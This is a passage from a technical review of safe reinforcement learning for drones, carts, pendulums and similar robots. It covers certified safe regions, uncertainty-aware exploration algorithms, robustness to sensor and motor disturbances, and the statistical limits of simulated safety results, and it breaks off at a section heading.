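The prediction is the same in both cases. The second command may be safe, but the learner has too little data to rule out a violation. If the errors are normally distributed, the chance of ending below the floor is about 0.13% in the first case and 6.7% in the second.

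One measurement can make several commands permissible. Suppose the uncertainty is 0.10 m for every command before any data arrive, and the sensor's noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 m. After the learner has measured the result of one command, the uncertainty for another command is:

uncertainty² = 0.10² − (0.10² × ρ)² / (0.10² + 0.01²)

Here ρ is the correlation the designer assumes between the two results. It is 1 for identical commands and approaches 0 as they become more different. The uncertainty falls to 0.045 m for ρ = 0.9 but only to 0.087 m for ρ = 0.5. If the predicted height is 0.25 m throughout, every command with a ρ of at least 0.67 now passes. The learner can next try a command near the edge of this range, which clears others further out.

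Before the first measurement, though, the uncertainty of 0.10 m rules out every command, so someone has to supply a first command that is known to be safe.

The drone may be at a safe height at the next step but falling too fast to stop. In *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues therefore calculated error bars for a whole planned trajectory. They required every plan to end in a terminal safe set, as with a predictive filter, and applied the method to a simulated inverted pendulum and a simulated cart-pole.

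### Certifying a region and expanding it

Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues certify a whole region of states instead of one plan at a time in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (2017). They define safety as staying inside this region of attraction, a set of states from which a given policy always brings the system back to its target without leaving the set.

To find the region, they use a Lyapunov function v, which works like the height of a ball in a bowl. It is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. If the policy lowers v at every step from every state with v ≤ c, the system can't climb out, so these states form a region of attraction. The learner knows the dynamics only approximately, so it uses the pessimistic end of the error bar:

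v(predicted next state) + L·β·uncertainty < v(present state)

where L is the steepest slope of v. A computer can't check infinitely many states, so the method checks a grid and demands an extra decrease at each point, large enough to cover the gaps.

An exploratory action has to meet a weaker condition. Suppose the certified region is v ≤ 1 and the system is at v = 0.6. An action with a predicted next value of 0.7 and a margin of 0.2 might take the system uphill, but no higher than 0.9. The learner may try it, because the certified policy can bring the system back from there. With a margin of 0.4 the worst case is 1.1, so the learner may not. The full procedure is:

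1. Start with a policy that is stable in some small region.
2. Improve the policy, using the current model of the dynamics.
3. Find the largest c for which the new policy passes the check at every grid point with v ≤ c.
4. Among the states and actions whose worst-case result stays inside that region, choose the one with the widest error bar.
5. Bring the system to that state with the certified policy, try the action, and add the result to the model.
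6. Repeat from step 2.

Berkenkamp and colleagues tried this on a simulated inverted pendulum whose motor was too weak to recover it beyond a certain angle. The learner's initial model had too small a mass and no friction, and the policy designed from it worked only when the pendulum was close to upright. The pendulum never fell during learning, and after 50 measurements the learner had a neural-network policy with a much larger certified safe region, which still lay inside the true safe region.

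That result doesn't fully test the theory. The theorem requires error bars that are correct for all states at once, and its formula gives a large β to ensure this. In the experiment, Berkenkamp and colleagues fixed β at 2 to speed up learning, which makes the error bars highly likely to be correct for each state separately. If the errors are normally distributed, a check that only just passes has about a 2.3% chance of being wrong. With 200 such checks and independent errors, the chance that at least one is wrong would be 99%. The real risk is lower because most checks pass by a wider margin and nearby errors are correlated, but the theorem doesn't bound it.

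The grid also limits the method to small systems. With 100 values per state component, a pendulum needs 10,000 grid points to cover its angle and speed, and the helicopter used by García and Fernández, which has 12 components, would need 10²⁴. The theory assumes no random disturbances, so a gust could push the system out of a certified region. Other methods model such disturbances explicitly.

### ActSafe: looking for informative data

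As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ACTSAFE*, object that the method of Berkenkamp and colleagues needs a simulator that can produce data for any chosen state. Their own algorithm, ActSafe, learns from complete episodes. It treats every rule for the dynamics that fits within the GP's error bars as plausible. A policy counts as safe if its expected cost stays within the budget d even under the worst of these plausible rules:

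largest expected cost over all plausible dynamics ≤ d

In the first stage, ActSafe ignores the reward. Among the safe policies, it chooses the one expected to pass through the most uncertain states and actions. The data narrow the error bars, so more policies meet the safety condition. In the second stage, it maximises reward under the same condition. A learner that pursued reward from the start could get stuck with a worse policy if the data needed to show that a better one was safe came only from low-reward policies.

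As and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, every episode's policy stays within budget with high probability, and the final policy is nearly the best one reachable from the starting set. The sufficient number of episodes grows at least with the sixth power of episode length, so doubling the length multiplies it by at least 64. This makes the proof of little use in planning a real experiment.

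They tested the GP version on a simulated pendulum and cart-pole. Each method explored for ten episodes and then had to swing the pole up using what it had learned.

| Method | Costs while exploring |
| --- | --- |
| ActSafe | none |
| ActSafe without pessimism, using only the average prediction | yes |
| OPAX, an exploration method without safety constraints | yes |

The second row is the most informative because that learner sought the same kind of data as ActSafe and differed only in ignoring the error bars when it checked safety. Its violations show that ActSafe stayed safe because of its pessimism rather than its choice of data. Pessimism also left ActSafe with a lower final reward than both other methods.

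GPs become impractical with camera images and large amounts of data, so As and colleagues used an ensemble of neural networks for these tasks. Each network learns the dynamics from the same data, and the disagreement between their predictions replaces the GP's error bar. Because untrained networks contain no useful information about danger, every learner had a warm-up period of 200,000 steps (200 full-length Safety Gym episodes) without a safety requirement. On a real robot, violations in this period would count as training violations.

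On Safety Gym tasks with ten seeds, ActSafe had far lower costs after the warm-up than CPO and two methods designed for images, LAMBDA and BSRP-Lag. Its reward was slightly lower than LAMBDA's. In three harder tasks, where the robot received no reward for merely getting closer to its goal, ActSafe earned much more reward than a learner that only pursued reward. It exceeded the cost limit once, in the GoToGoal task. ActSafe incurred no costs in the GP experiments, but it did incur some with neural networks.

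### Checking a finite set of possible worlds

Finding the worst of infinitely many plausible dynamics is generally intractable, so practical versions of ActSafe approximate it. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replace this search with a finite list. Their algorithm, SBSRL, works as follows:

1. Draw M complete rules for the dynamics at random from the GP, before learning starts.
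2. As data arrive, clip each rule wherever it leaves the GP's error bars.
3. Choose the policy with the highest predicted reward whose expected cost is at most d − Δ under every one of the M rules. The margin Δ allows for the difference between the real system and the closest rule on the list.
4. Require the policy to pass through a minimum amount of uncertainty. If the most rewarding safe policy already does, this requirement changes nothing.
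5. Run the policy for an episode, update the GP and repeat from step 2. Stop when no safe policy meets the minimum, because the learner then knows the dynamics well enough for every policy that it considers safe.

The proof works if at least one rule on the list is close to the truth everywhere. If ζ is the largest permitted difference, the required margin is:

Δ = ζ·√n·T²·C/σ

where n is the number of state components, T is the number of steps, C is the largest cost per step and σ is the standard deviation of the random variation in each step. For a drone with two state components, 200 steps, a maximum cost of 1 and σ = 0.01, the margin is about 5.7 million times ζ. To subtract no more than 1 from a budget of 2, one rule would have to predict the drone's height to within 0.2 micrometres in every situation.

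The theorem also gives a number of rules that is sufficient:

M ≥ log(δ) / log(1 − exp(−n·(B²/2 + φ)))

Here δ is the allowed chance that no rule is close enough, B limits how far the real dynamics differ from the designer's initial model, and φ grows as ζ shrinks. With δ = 0.05, B = 2 and φ = 10 (an optimistic value for such a small ζ), the drone would need about 80 billion rules. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the number can be large and report that far fewer were enough in their experiments, but the theorem does not guarantee safety with so few.

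The SBSRL experiments used the pendulum and cart-pole tasks from the ActSafe paper, with five seeds. SBSRL stayed within the cost limit at every iteration and reached nearly the best possible reward. A version that checked only the average prediction violated the limit on both tasks. This agrees with the ActSafe ablation, but the two papers share authors and an experimental set-up, so it isn't fully independent confirmation. On the pendulum, SBSRL also found a good policy sooner than versions of ActSafe that only explored for their first three or five episodes.

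Vignola and colleagues also ran a hardware trial with a remote-controlled race car. The car had to reach a goal behind a stack of tyres while receiving 60 commands a second, with delays in both the motors and the position tracking. The safety limit applied to the kinetic energy lost in collisions. The learner used an ensemble of neural networks and started from recorded real drives, then continued learning on the track. In three runs with different seeds, it earned more reward than the starting policy and stayed within the safety limit. A baseline that used only the ensemble's average estimate of the energy loss lost more energy in collisions. These results come from learning on a real car rather than in simulation, but three runs on one track can't rule out rare collisions.

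Vignola and colleagues emphasize that their guarantee covers expected cost, not the cost of every episode. ActSafe's guarantee has the same limitation, so with a budget of 2, the drone policy from the first section that crashes in one flight out of 50 would satisfy both guarantees. Extending the guarantee to constraints on every step remains future work, as does learning without someone resetting the machine after each episode.

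### Falling back on a safe policy before the budget runs out

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, return to the idea of a safe baseline, but they decide when to use it by predicting costs instead of measuring familiarity. Their algorithm, SOOPER, starts with a cautious policy trained on recorded data or in a simulator. At each step, it lets the learner act only if:

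cost so far + pessimistic future cost < d

The future cost covers the learner's proposed action followed by the cautious policy, with later costs discounted. If the sum reaches the budget, the cautious policy acts instead.

For example, a drone has a cost budget of 2 and has already incurred a cost of 0.5. If the pessimistic estimate of the future cost of a proposed descent is 1.2, the total is 1.7 and the drone may descend. If the model is less certain and the estimate is 1.6, the total is 2.1 and the cautious policy takes over. With a budget of zero, the condition can never hold, so the cautious policy would control every step and the learner would never try anything.

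The learner practises in its own model of the dynamics. An imagined episode ends whenever the cautious policy would take over, and the learner then receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward that policy would go on to earn. The learner therefore gains from keeping control only if it can earn more than that estimate. Wendl and colleagues use this design to bound the total reward lost over all of learning. They contrast their method with ActSafe, which may perform poorly while it explores because it ignores reward then.

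To make the future cost pessimistic, SOOPER adds a penalty for uncertainty to the cost of each step. The proof multiplies the uncertainty by:

λ = C·γ/(1−γ) · (1 + √n)·β/σ

With C = 1, γ = 0.99, β = 2 and the same n and σ as in the earlier drone example, λ is about 48,000. An uncertainty of one millimetre at a single step would then add 48 to a cost estimate that has to stay below 2. With λ this large, the cautious policy would control the drone until the model was extremely precise. A smaller λ allows more exploration, but the proof no longer applies.

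Wendl and colleagues report that SOOPER was safer and earned more reward than other safe exploration methods in Safety Gym and the Real-World RL suite. Some learners started from policies trained on recorded data and others from policies trained in a simulator. The researchers also report that SOOPER remained safe while learning on real hardware.

### What happens when an assumption is false

The guarantees of Berkenkamp, As, Vignola, Wendl and their colleagues all depend on smooth dynamics, error bars that contain the true values, and a safe start. The learner cannot get any of these entirely from its own data, because it needs them before it can collect data safely.

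The smoothness assumption lets a learner draw conclusions about actions it hasn't tried. In the example with one measurement, a command with an assumed correlation of 0.67 barely passed, with an uncertainty of 0.0745 m. Suppose the drone's response changes twice as fast from one command to the next as the designer assumed. With the usual bell-shaped correlation curve, the true correlation is about 0.2 and the correct uncertainty is 0.098 m. The pessimistic height is then 0.054 m instead of 0.101 m, so the learner should have rejected the command. The problem is worse where the response jumps, for example when a robot's foot touches the ground. Berkenkamp and colleagues note that in a discontinuous system, even a slight change to the policy can lead to drastically different behaviour.

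Error bars can also be too narrow because the model underestimates the noise or has the wrong form. If the drone's model reports an uncertainty of 0.05 m when the correct value is 0.10 m, the learner accepts a command with a 6.7% chance of a violation as if the chance were 0.13%. To compensate with a larger β, the designer would need to know how much too narrow the error bars were. Error bars that are too wide are safe but may stop the learner from ever expanding its region.

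If the starting policy is unsafe, it can violate the constraint in the first episode, and the learner may keep returning to it as a fallback. Wendl and colleagues need a starting policy that is safe in a particularly strong sense. It must satisfy the constraint under all dynamics plausible at the start, and from every state its future cost must be no higher than that of the best permitted policy. A policy that is safe in normal flight but can't recover from a steep dive would fail this requirement.

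Even with a good starting policy, a learner may be unable to reach some safe policies without passing through unsafe ones. Suppose a drone can fly safely above or below a power line, and the best route is below. If every gradual change from the upper route to the lower one passes through the line, a learner that starts above will never reach the lower route by small safe changes. Vignola and colleagues therefore guarantee a nearly optimal result only among policies connected to the starting policies by a continuous path of safe policies.

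Replacing the GP with neural networks removes the proof that the error bars are correct. Suppose five networks predict heights between 0.24 and 0.26 m for a command that nobody has tried. The predictions differ so little that the command passes easily. But all five networks learned from the same data, and if those data contain nothing similar, they can all predict about 0.25 m when the drone would sink to 0.05 m. Checking the constraint under each network separately, as SBSRL does, doesn't help if all of them make the same mistake.

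As and colleagues point out that their theory extends to any model with correct error bars, and that methods exist for recalibrating neural networks. But recalibration compares a model's predictions with data already collected, so it does little to check the error bars in unfamiliar states, where an exploring learner most needs them to be right. The data available before learning is therefore especially important. Recorded drives that include hard braking near the tyres, for instance, would give the race car's networks a basis for predicting a collision there, while drives that stayed far away would not.

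## How do learners fare when they are trained under disturbances?

A machine that learns outside a simulator has noisy sensors and imperfect motors from the first episode. These disturbances can make its safeguards fail during training. They also affect what it learns, so the finished policy may be safer or less safe than one trained without them.

### A safety filter with a faulty sensor

In the earlier safety-layer example, a cart at position 0.9 must not cross a limit of 1.0. The filter predicts that an action a will move the cart to 0.9 + 0.2a, so it cuts a proposed action of 1.0 to 0.5, and the cart stops exactly at the limit.

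Now suppose the position sensor reads 0.05 too low. The filter predicts 0.85 + 0.2a and allows an action of 0.75, which takes the cart to 1.05. The sensor then reads 1.00, so the filter blocks any further advance but doesn't send the cart back. If the cost signal comes from the same sensor, the learner receives no cost for the violation.

A designer who knows that the error never exceeds 0.05 can restore safety by tightening the filter's limit to 0.95. The table shows the effect on a cart at 0.9 when the policy proposes an action of 1.0.

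| Sensor error | Action allowed, limit 1.0 | True next position | Action allowed, limit 0.95 | True next position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 too low | 0.75 | 1.05 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| none | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.95 |
| 0.05 too high | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.90 |

This restricts the cart's movement. With a correct reading, the cart can take only half the action that would be safe, and with a reading that is too high it can't advance at all. Motor errors restrict it further. If the motor can deliver up to 0.1 more than commanded, the cart can travel another 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, so the limit has to drop to 0.93.

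Gaussian errors are unbounded, so tightening the limit can't remove the risk completely. If each reading has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the policy always pushes against the tightened limit of 0.95, the cart is past 1.0 in about 16% of steps. To reduce this to 1%, the designer would have to lower the filter's limit to about 0.88.

### Noise that also reaches the recovery policy

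The number of falls is roughly the number of times the recovery policy takes over multiplied by the share of those recoveries that fail, so doubling both would quadruple the falls. In the main experiments of *SafeExplorer*, 8.7% of recoveries on the four-legged Ant ended in a fall, more than 40 times the rate on HalfCheetah. Motor noise can increase both the number of recoveries and the share that fail, because it pushes the main policy out of its safe region more often and makes the recovery policy's corrections less accurate.

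Noise also affects the value that the learning method calculates for a state that triggers recovery. This value is exact only if the same recovery always has the same result, so with noise it becomes an estimate from a single sample. The corrected gradient still works, because random motor errors act like part of the physics.

### Exploring less when disturbances are large

A learner can compensate for outside disturbances, which it can't remove, by reducing its own exploration noise. Okawa, Sasaki and colleagues (2022) apply this idea in *Safe Exploration Method for Reinforcement Learning under Existence of Disturbance*. They require the system to satisfy its constraints with at least a chosen probability η at every step, while a normally distributed disturbance acts on it.

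The designer supplies an approximate linear model, the largest error of that model, and the mean and spread of the disturbance. For the cart, with a disturbance that averages zero, the rule reduces to:

z · √(0.2²·σ² + σ_w²) ≤ 1.0 − predicted next position − δ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the exploration noise, σ_w is that of the disturbance, δ is the model's largest error, and z is the number of standard deviations that gives the required probability. The left side is the room that the two kinds of noise need together, and the right side is the room available. With σ_w = 0.02, δ = 0.01 and a required probability of 99% for the next step (z = 2.33), the largest permitted exploration noise is:

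| Predicted next position | Largest σ |
| --- | --- |
| 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 0.90 | 0.17 |
| 0.94 | 0.04 |
| 0.95 | no exploration allowed |

The full method has three cases:

1. If the state is safe and there is enough room, the learner explores with noise no larger than the rule permits.
2. If the state is safe but the disturbance alone could use up the room, the learner takes a conservative action that keeps the system safe with high probability.
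3. If the state is unsafe, the learner follows a sequence of conservative actions that brings the system back within a set number of steps.

The third case is necessary because normally distributed disturbances will occasionally exceed any margin. Okawa and colleagues prove that the method meets the chosen probability at every step and give conditions under which a designer can construct the conservative actions. An earlier version ignored disturbances and assumed that an action of zero would always keep the system safe.

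The backup has to be very reliable. With η = 0.95 and 200 steps per episode, its conservative actions must bring the system back in time with a probability above 99.97%. Even then, a 95% probability of being safe at each step allows an average of ten unsafe steps per episode. To stay within its cost budget of 2, the drone would need η = 0.99.

The guarantee also depends on the designer using the correct standard deviation for the disturbance. If the designer assumes 0.02 but the true value is 0.04, a cart with a predicted position of 0.90 and the largest permitted exploration crosses the limit in about 4% of cases instead of 1%. The method also assumes that the controller can read the state exactly, so it doesn't protect the cart with the faulty sensor. Okawa and colleagues tested it only in simulation, on an inverted pendulum and a robot arm made of linked bars.

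### Measuring the disturbance in flight

A designer who doesn't know how large the disturbance will be can assume a worst case for the whole task, but the learner then gets little practice wherever that assumption is too pessimistic. In *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with Reduced Conservativeness*, Hadjiloizou, Welle and colleagues (2026) estimated the disturbance during flight instead. They flew a small drone, a Crazyflie 2.1, through a narrowing canyon in their laboratory, where air from the propellers bounced off the walls.

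At each step, their system works as follows:

1. It subtracts the predicted next state from the measured one. The difference is the disturbance.
2. A regression model uses the recent states, commands and disturbances to predict the mean and standard deviation of the disturbance over the next few steps. The assumed range is the mean plus or minus three standard deviations.
3. It calculates every state that the drone could reach if it carried out the learner's command under any disturbance in that range.
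4. It accepts the command if none of those states touches an obstacle and the drone could get back to its present state from all of them. Otherwise a conventional controller takes over, and the learner skips that training step.

Hadjiloizou and colleagues made five flights with this system and five with a fixed worst-case range. In the canyon, the check accepted 63.1% of the learner's commands with the learned range and 24.99% with the fixed one, averaged over the grid cells that the drone visited. In the narrowest part, the conventional controller took over for long stretches with the fixed range but only sporadically with the learned one, so the learned range gave the learner far more steps to train on.

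These percentages measure how restrictive the check was, not how safe the drone was. A smaller disturbance range lets more commands through, even if the range is wrong. Even with perfect predictions of a normal distribution, a given component of the disturbance falls outside three standard deviations about once in 370 steps, or about every seven seconds at the drone's 50 steps a second. One such error rarely causes a crash, but a sudden change could. Hadjiloizou and colleagues say their system isn't designed to handle someone abruptly pushing the drone.

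The learner also had an easier task than most. Its training moved its commands towards those of the conventional controller rather than towards higher reward, so it did little to encourage dangerous commands. A motion-capture system supplied the drone's true position, so this study doesn't cover sensor errors either.

### Early results on the cart-pole

Yuan and colleagues published the safe-control-gym suite in 2021, along with the first comparisons on it. These suggested that whether training under disturbances produces a safer controller depends on the disturbance.

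The first experiment compared how quickly controllers learned to respect constraints on the cart-pole. Two of the methods started from a model of the system whose parameters were 150% too high. One was a predictive controller that corrected its model with a Gaussian process, and the other was a control barrier function with a learned correction. Both needed far less data than PPO with a safety layer to reduce violations. Once trained, all three violated the constraints about equally often, so the prior model mainly reduced violations during learning. PPO without a safety layer also improved but remained worse than the two model-based methods.

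They then added white noise to the action, which they call input noise, and separately changed the pole's length. A policy trained against an adversary that disturbed its actions withstood action noise well but was less robust to changes in pole length. Training another policy with poles of varying length made it more robust than ordinary PPO.

The controllers that used a model seemed less affected by the pole's length than the ones that didn't, but they handled action noise no better. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the predictive controller was at a particular disadvantage with noise because it issued commands less often to save computing time, so noise accumulated between commands.

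### Training against harmful sensor errors

Liu and colleagues used their maximum-cost and maximum-reward perturbations for training as well as testing. They changed PPO-Lagrangian as follows:

1. Run the policy on false sensor readings chosen by one of the two perturbations, and record the rewards and costs that result.
2. Update the policy and the penalty weight from those episodes, so that the budget applies to the cost under false readings.
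3. Update the critics that choose the false readings.
4. Raise the largest allowed error ε a little, and repeat.

The errors start small because strong ones could stop the learner from exploring the task at all. Unlike a safety filter, this method needs no separate allowance for noise, because the measured cost already includes the effects of noise. But like other methods that learn from measured cost, it doesn't prevent violations during training.

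The table shows the average cost of the finished policies, again over five seeds with 50 episodes each. The cost budget was 5, and the test's sensor errors were as large as the largest in training. The last column shows how much less reward the policies earned than an ordinarily trained policy when there were no sensor errors.

| Task | Trained on maximum-cost: cost under maximum-cost / maximum-reward | Trained on maximum-reward: cost under maximum-cost / maximum-reward | Loss of normal reward |
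| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Car, Run | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 10% / 11% |
| Drone, Run | 3.0 / 13.5 | 3.6 / 6.6 | 24% / 35% |
| Ant, Run | 2.2 / 5.3 | 1.0 / 1.6 | 12% / 15% |
| Car, Circle | 1.4 / 9.0 | 2.2 / 1.7 | 40% / 39% |
| Drone, Circle | 0.9 / 11.2 | 6.8 / 2.4 | 56% / 49% |
| Ant, Circle | 1.9 / 9.0 | 5.7 / 3.0 | 35% / 34% |

The car's "Run" task is the clear success. Its cost under these errors fell from 184 to almost zero, while its reward fell by about a tenth. The trained car appears to have left just enough margin for the errors. It earned about 500 with correct readings and about 550 with false ones, still slightly less than the 561 that an ordinary policy earns near its limit.

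Gains were smaller on the other tasks. Policies trained on maximum-cost errors stayed within budget under those errors on all six tasks, but exceeded it on five under maximum-reward errors. Most of these costs were still far below those of ordinary policies, but on the drone's "Circle" task the cost fell only from 20.0 to 11.2, while the reward fell by more than half.

This can happen because the critics only approximate the maximum-cost perturbation. Liu and colleagues point out that a policy within budget under the true maximum-cost perturbation is within budget under every error of the same size. Here, as in the earlier tests, another error of that size produced a higher cost than the one the critics found.

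Random noise was a poor substitute for chosen errors in training. A car trained on random noise still had a cost of 183.8 on "Run" under both perturbations. For the drone on "Run", training on random noise reduced the cost under maximum-cost errors from 79 to 0.04, but raised it from 1.8 to 31.4 under errors that caused the largest change of action in states with a high predicted cost.

Liu and colleagues also tried regularisation. The policy trains on correct readings, but the training objective adds a penalty if a false reading would change the policy's action probabilities. This makes the policy less sensitive to changes in its sensor readings. The team chose the false readings in three ways: to change the action the most, to maximise cost, or to maximise reward.

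On the car's "Run" task, the regularised policies had costs of 3 to 26, much lower than the ordinary policy's. On its "Circle" task, they had costs of 84 to 126, so they were mostly no safer than the ordinary policy. In four of the 12 cases where the false readings maximised cost or reward, the regularised policy barely learned its task.

### The same controllers under a different search

Fan and colleagues retested the controllers that Liu and colleagues had released, using their own method, which chooses sensor errors without access to the policy. This table compares the two sets of results for the car's "Circle" task.

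| Training | Cost in the original tests, maximum-cost / maximum-reward, ε = 0.05 | Cost in the retest, ε = 0.10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 38.6 / 89.2 | 96.8 |
| With random noise | 70.9 / 95.2 | 71.9 |
| Against maximum-cost errors | 1.4 / 9.0 | 65.1 |
| Against maximum-reward errors | 2.2 / 1.7 | 66.6 |
| Regularised, largest change of action | 126.3 / 94.2 | 56.1 |
| Regularised, maximum-cost | 91.1 / 87.6 | 0.8 |
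| Regularised, maximum-reward | 99.3 / 83.9 | 31.3 |

The safety ranking almost reversed in the retest. The adversarially trained controllers, by far the safest in the original tests, did little better than the ordinary one. One of the regularised variants, which had been very unsafe, had almost no violations.

On the drone's "Run" task, the controllers trained on random or chosen errors had costs between 108 and 259, worse than the ordinary controller's 65.6. The variant regularised with maximum-cost errors had a cost of zero. Here too, greater safety came with lower reward. Fan and colleagues cite a normal reward of 553 for regularised training, compared with 1,137 for ordinary training.

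The comparison has two weaknesses. The retest used one controller per type of training, while the original figures average five. The retest also used larger errors. The car had trained with errors of up to 0.05 but was retested at 0.10, and the drones faced errors four times as large as in training. Some of the failures may therefore come from the size of the errors rather than from how the search chose them.

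The larger size of the errors only partly explains the failures, though. The car controllers trained under disturbances failed against chosen errors of 0.10, but against random errors of the same size they were still much safer than the ordinary controller, with costs of 0.1 to 15 compared with 48.

The cost of 0.8 doesn't prove that the regularised controller is robust either. The cost rose to 7.5 when the search could use the controller's own network. Liu and colleagues had already found costs of around 90 for this type of training with errors half as large, though they averaged over different training runs.

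Training a controller to resist attacks also doesn't make it unpredictable to an attacker. Fan and colleagues built attacks from recordings of ordinary controllers and used them on defended ones. These attacks led to higher costs than random noise did in 40 of 54 cases.

### Why robustness often fails to carry over

Robustness to one disturbance often fails to carry over to another because the behavior a learner acquires can depend on its training conditions. Suppose the drone that hovers at 1.0 m, above a floor of 0.9 m, trains with a height sensor that always reads 0.15 m too high. It can learn to hold a reading of 1.15 m, which keeps its true height at 1.0 m. If somebody then repairs the sensor, the drone will hover at a true height of 1.15 m, which is unsafe if the room has a ceiling limit of 1.10 m.

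A drone can also become more robust by staying farther from the limit. If it hovers at 1.15 m with a correct sensor and no ceiling, it has 25 cm to spare. That margin protects it from a faulty sensor, a weak motor or a downward gust, even if it never encountered that disturbance in training. However, the margin only helps against disturbances that push the drone down, and it lowers the reward if the task is to hover at 1.0 m.

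Keeping more distance from the limit lowers the reward, so the learner has no incentive to keep more than the training disturbances require. The car on the "Run" task seems to have kept just enough for errors of 0.05, so larger errors, or errors that a better search would find, could push it over its limit. A policy can also lose reward without keeping enough distance. On the "Circle" task, the adversarially trained cars lost about 40% of their reward and still failed the retest.

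Staying far from a limit also doesn't help much if the disturbance changes how the system responds. A policy trained to resist pushes on the cart isn't prepared for the different timing of a longer pole. It needs training on poles of different lengths, or a way to detect the change.

### Training in situations that the policy has not mastered

A designer can't list every disturbance in advance. In *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, Prashant and Easwaran (2026) instead look for situations where they can't yet tell whether the policy is safe, and train it in those situations.

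The method starts with a policy trained by ordinary PPO and records 1,000 episodes. A neural network compresses each state into a short list of numbers, so that similar states lie close together. The method then draws two boundaries around the starting states, a strict one containing states that look safe and a looser one containing states that might be safe. States between the two boundaries are uncertain. In a second phase, the policy trains from starting positions whose recorded episodes passed through or near these uncertain states.

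The two boundaries come with a lower and an upper bound on the probability that an episode violates the constraint. The calculation behind them, which applies a general theorem about learning from samples, has the form:

bound = (K + √(2·K·ln(1/δ))) / N

N is the number of recorded episodes and δ is the allowed chance that the bound is wrong. K is the number of violations (episodes that break the condition being checked) plus the number of adjustable parameters in the boundary, minus one. With N = 1,000, δ = 0.001, 11 parameters and 50 violations, K is 60 and the bound is 8.9%. With no violations, the bound is still 2.2%, so 1,000 episodes aren't enough to certify that a policy fails less than once in 10,000.

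Prashant and Easwaran compared several ways of running the second phase, each for 100,000 episodes. The table gives the lower and upper bounds on the probability of a violation.

| Second phase | Ant | Cart-pole |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary PPO | 0.20–0.45 | 0.21–0.43 |
| PPO with Gaussian noise in the dynamics | 0.12–0.51 | 0.12–0.51 |
| Adversarial training of increasing difficulty | 0.09–0.24 | 0.10–0.19 |
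| Generated scenarios | 0.09–0.18 | 0.10–0.15 |

Training with random noise lowered the lower bound but raised the upper one, so it is unclear from the bounds whether the policy became safer or less safe. The policy also earned less reward than one trained with ordinary PPO, especially on the cart-pole, where it scored 0.62 out of 1 instead of 0.91. Training on generated scenarios gave the narrowest range between the bounds and the lowest upper bound on both tasks, without a comparable loss of reward. Adversarial training came second.

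Even the best result permits a violation in up to 15% of episodes, which would be far too many for a real machine. The bounds also hold only if the recorded episodes are representative of those in use. If a motor weakens or a sensor starts to drift after training, they no longer are, and the tester has to record new episodes under the new conditions before the bounds are valid again.

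## What do results from simulated control tasks show about safety?

Most of the evidence in the earlier sections comes from tables of simulated runs. These tables can mislead readers about the simulated system itself, and even a sound result may not hold for a real machine.

### No violations in 50 episodes

Suppose a table reports no violations in 50 independent episodes. The earlier calculation of how many episodes a tester needs also works in reverse. To find the highest violation rate p that is still plausible at 95% confidence, set the chance of seeing no violations to 5%:

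(1 − p)⁵⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058

So the policy may still break its constraint in up to 5.8% of episodes. When many episodes are run, this upper limit is close to 3 divided by the number of episodes.

| Episodes without a violation | Highest plausible violation rate (95% confidence) |
| --- | --- |
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 5,000 | 0.06% |

A stricter standard requires more runs. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026) uses a 1% limit on the probability of a violation per run, with 99% confidence. To show that a controller meets this standard, a tester needs 459 independent runs with no violations.

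Consecutive steps in an episode are nearly identical, so counting the 15,000 steps in fifty 300-step episodes as independent tests overstates the evidence. Rounding can also hide violations. Two unsafe steps in 50 episodes give an average of 0.04 unsafe steps per episode, which appears as 0.0 in many tables.

A report of zero violations may cover only some of a controller's constraints. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) reports no hard-constraint violations in 5,000 simulated episodes, which puts the rate below about 0.06% on the simple terrain used for the test. The same policy exceeded one of its soft limits 6.45% of the time. The paper notes that this percentage does not measure how far the robot exceeded the limit, so a brief, slight excess and a long, severe one can produce the same figure.

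### Ten seeds can still mislead

In one experiment, *SafeExplorer* trained the simulated HalfCheetah robot with and without random noise on its actions, using ten seeds for each condition. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.10 seems to have more than doubled the average number of falls during training, from 164 ± 211 to 388 ± 329.

The numbers after the ± signs are standard deviations between runs. The uncertainty of the difference between the two averages is its standard error:

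√(211²/10 + 329²/10) ≈ 124

Average falls rose from 164 to 388, an increase of 224, or about 1.8 standard errors. If noise had no effect on falls, a difference at least this large would occur by chance roughly one time in eleven, so the experiment suggests that noise increases falls but doesn't establish it. The evidence that noise reduces performance is much stronger, because the reward dropped from 4,609 to 2,813, or 3.9 standard errors. If the measured averages and spreads are correct, an 80% chance of confirming the increase in falls would have required about 24 seeds per setting.

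In the runs without noise, the standard deviation is larger than the average. Falls can't be negative, so a few bad runs must account for a large share of them, and one more bad run can change the average a lot. *SafeExplorer* also reports two batches of ten HalfCheetah runs with identical settings, which averaged 15.3 and 33 falls. The noise experiment's counts are higher because it used a wider safe region. Ordinary PPO averaged 3,899 falls, so the reduction is a factor of 255 with one batch and 118 with the other. Both reductions are large enough to show that the method reduces falls during training, but the exact factor is unreliable.

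### Crashes that lower the cost

A disturbance that makes a drone crash early can lower the total cost while making the drone more dangerous. In the "Circle" tests by Fan and colleagues, up to 94% of flights ended early. The average cost per episode fell from 54.8 at an error size of 0.05 to 43.2 at 0.10, while the violations per step kept rising.

With the smallest errors, the drone had 0.092 violations per step, or 27.6 over a full flight of 300 steps. With the largest, it had 0.264 per step, but a flight that ends after 100 steps would have only 26.4 in total and so appear slightly safer. A tester can avoid this mistake by reporting the violations per step and the share of episodes that ended early alongside the total, or by counting every step lost to a crash as unsafe.

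### Good rewards, poor safety

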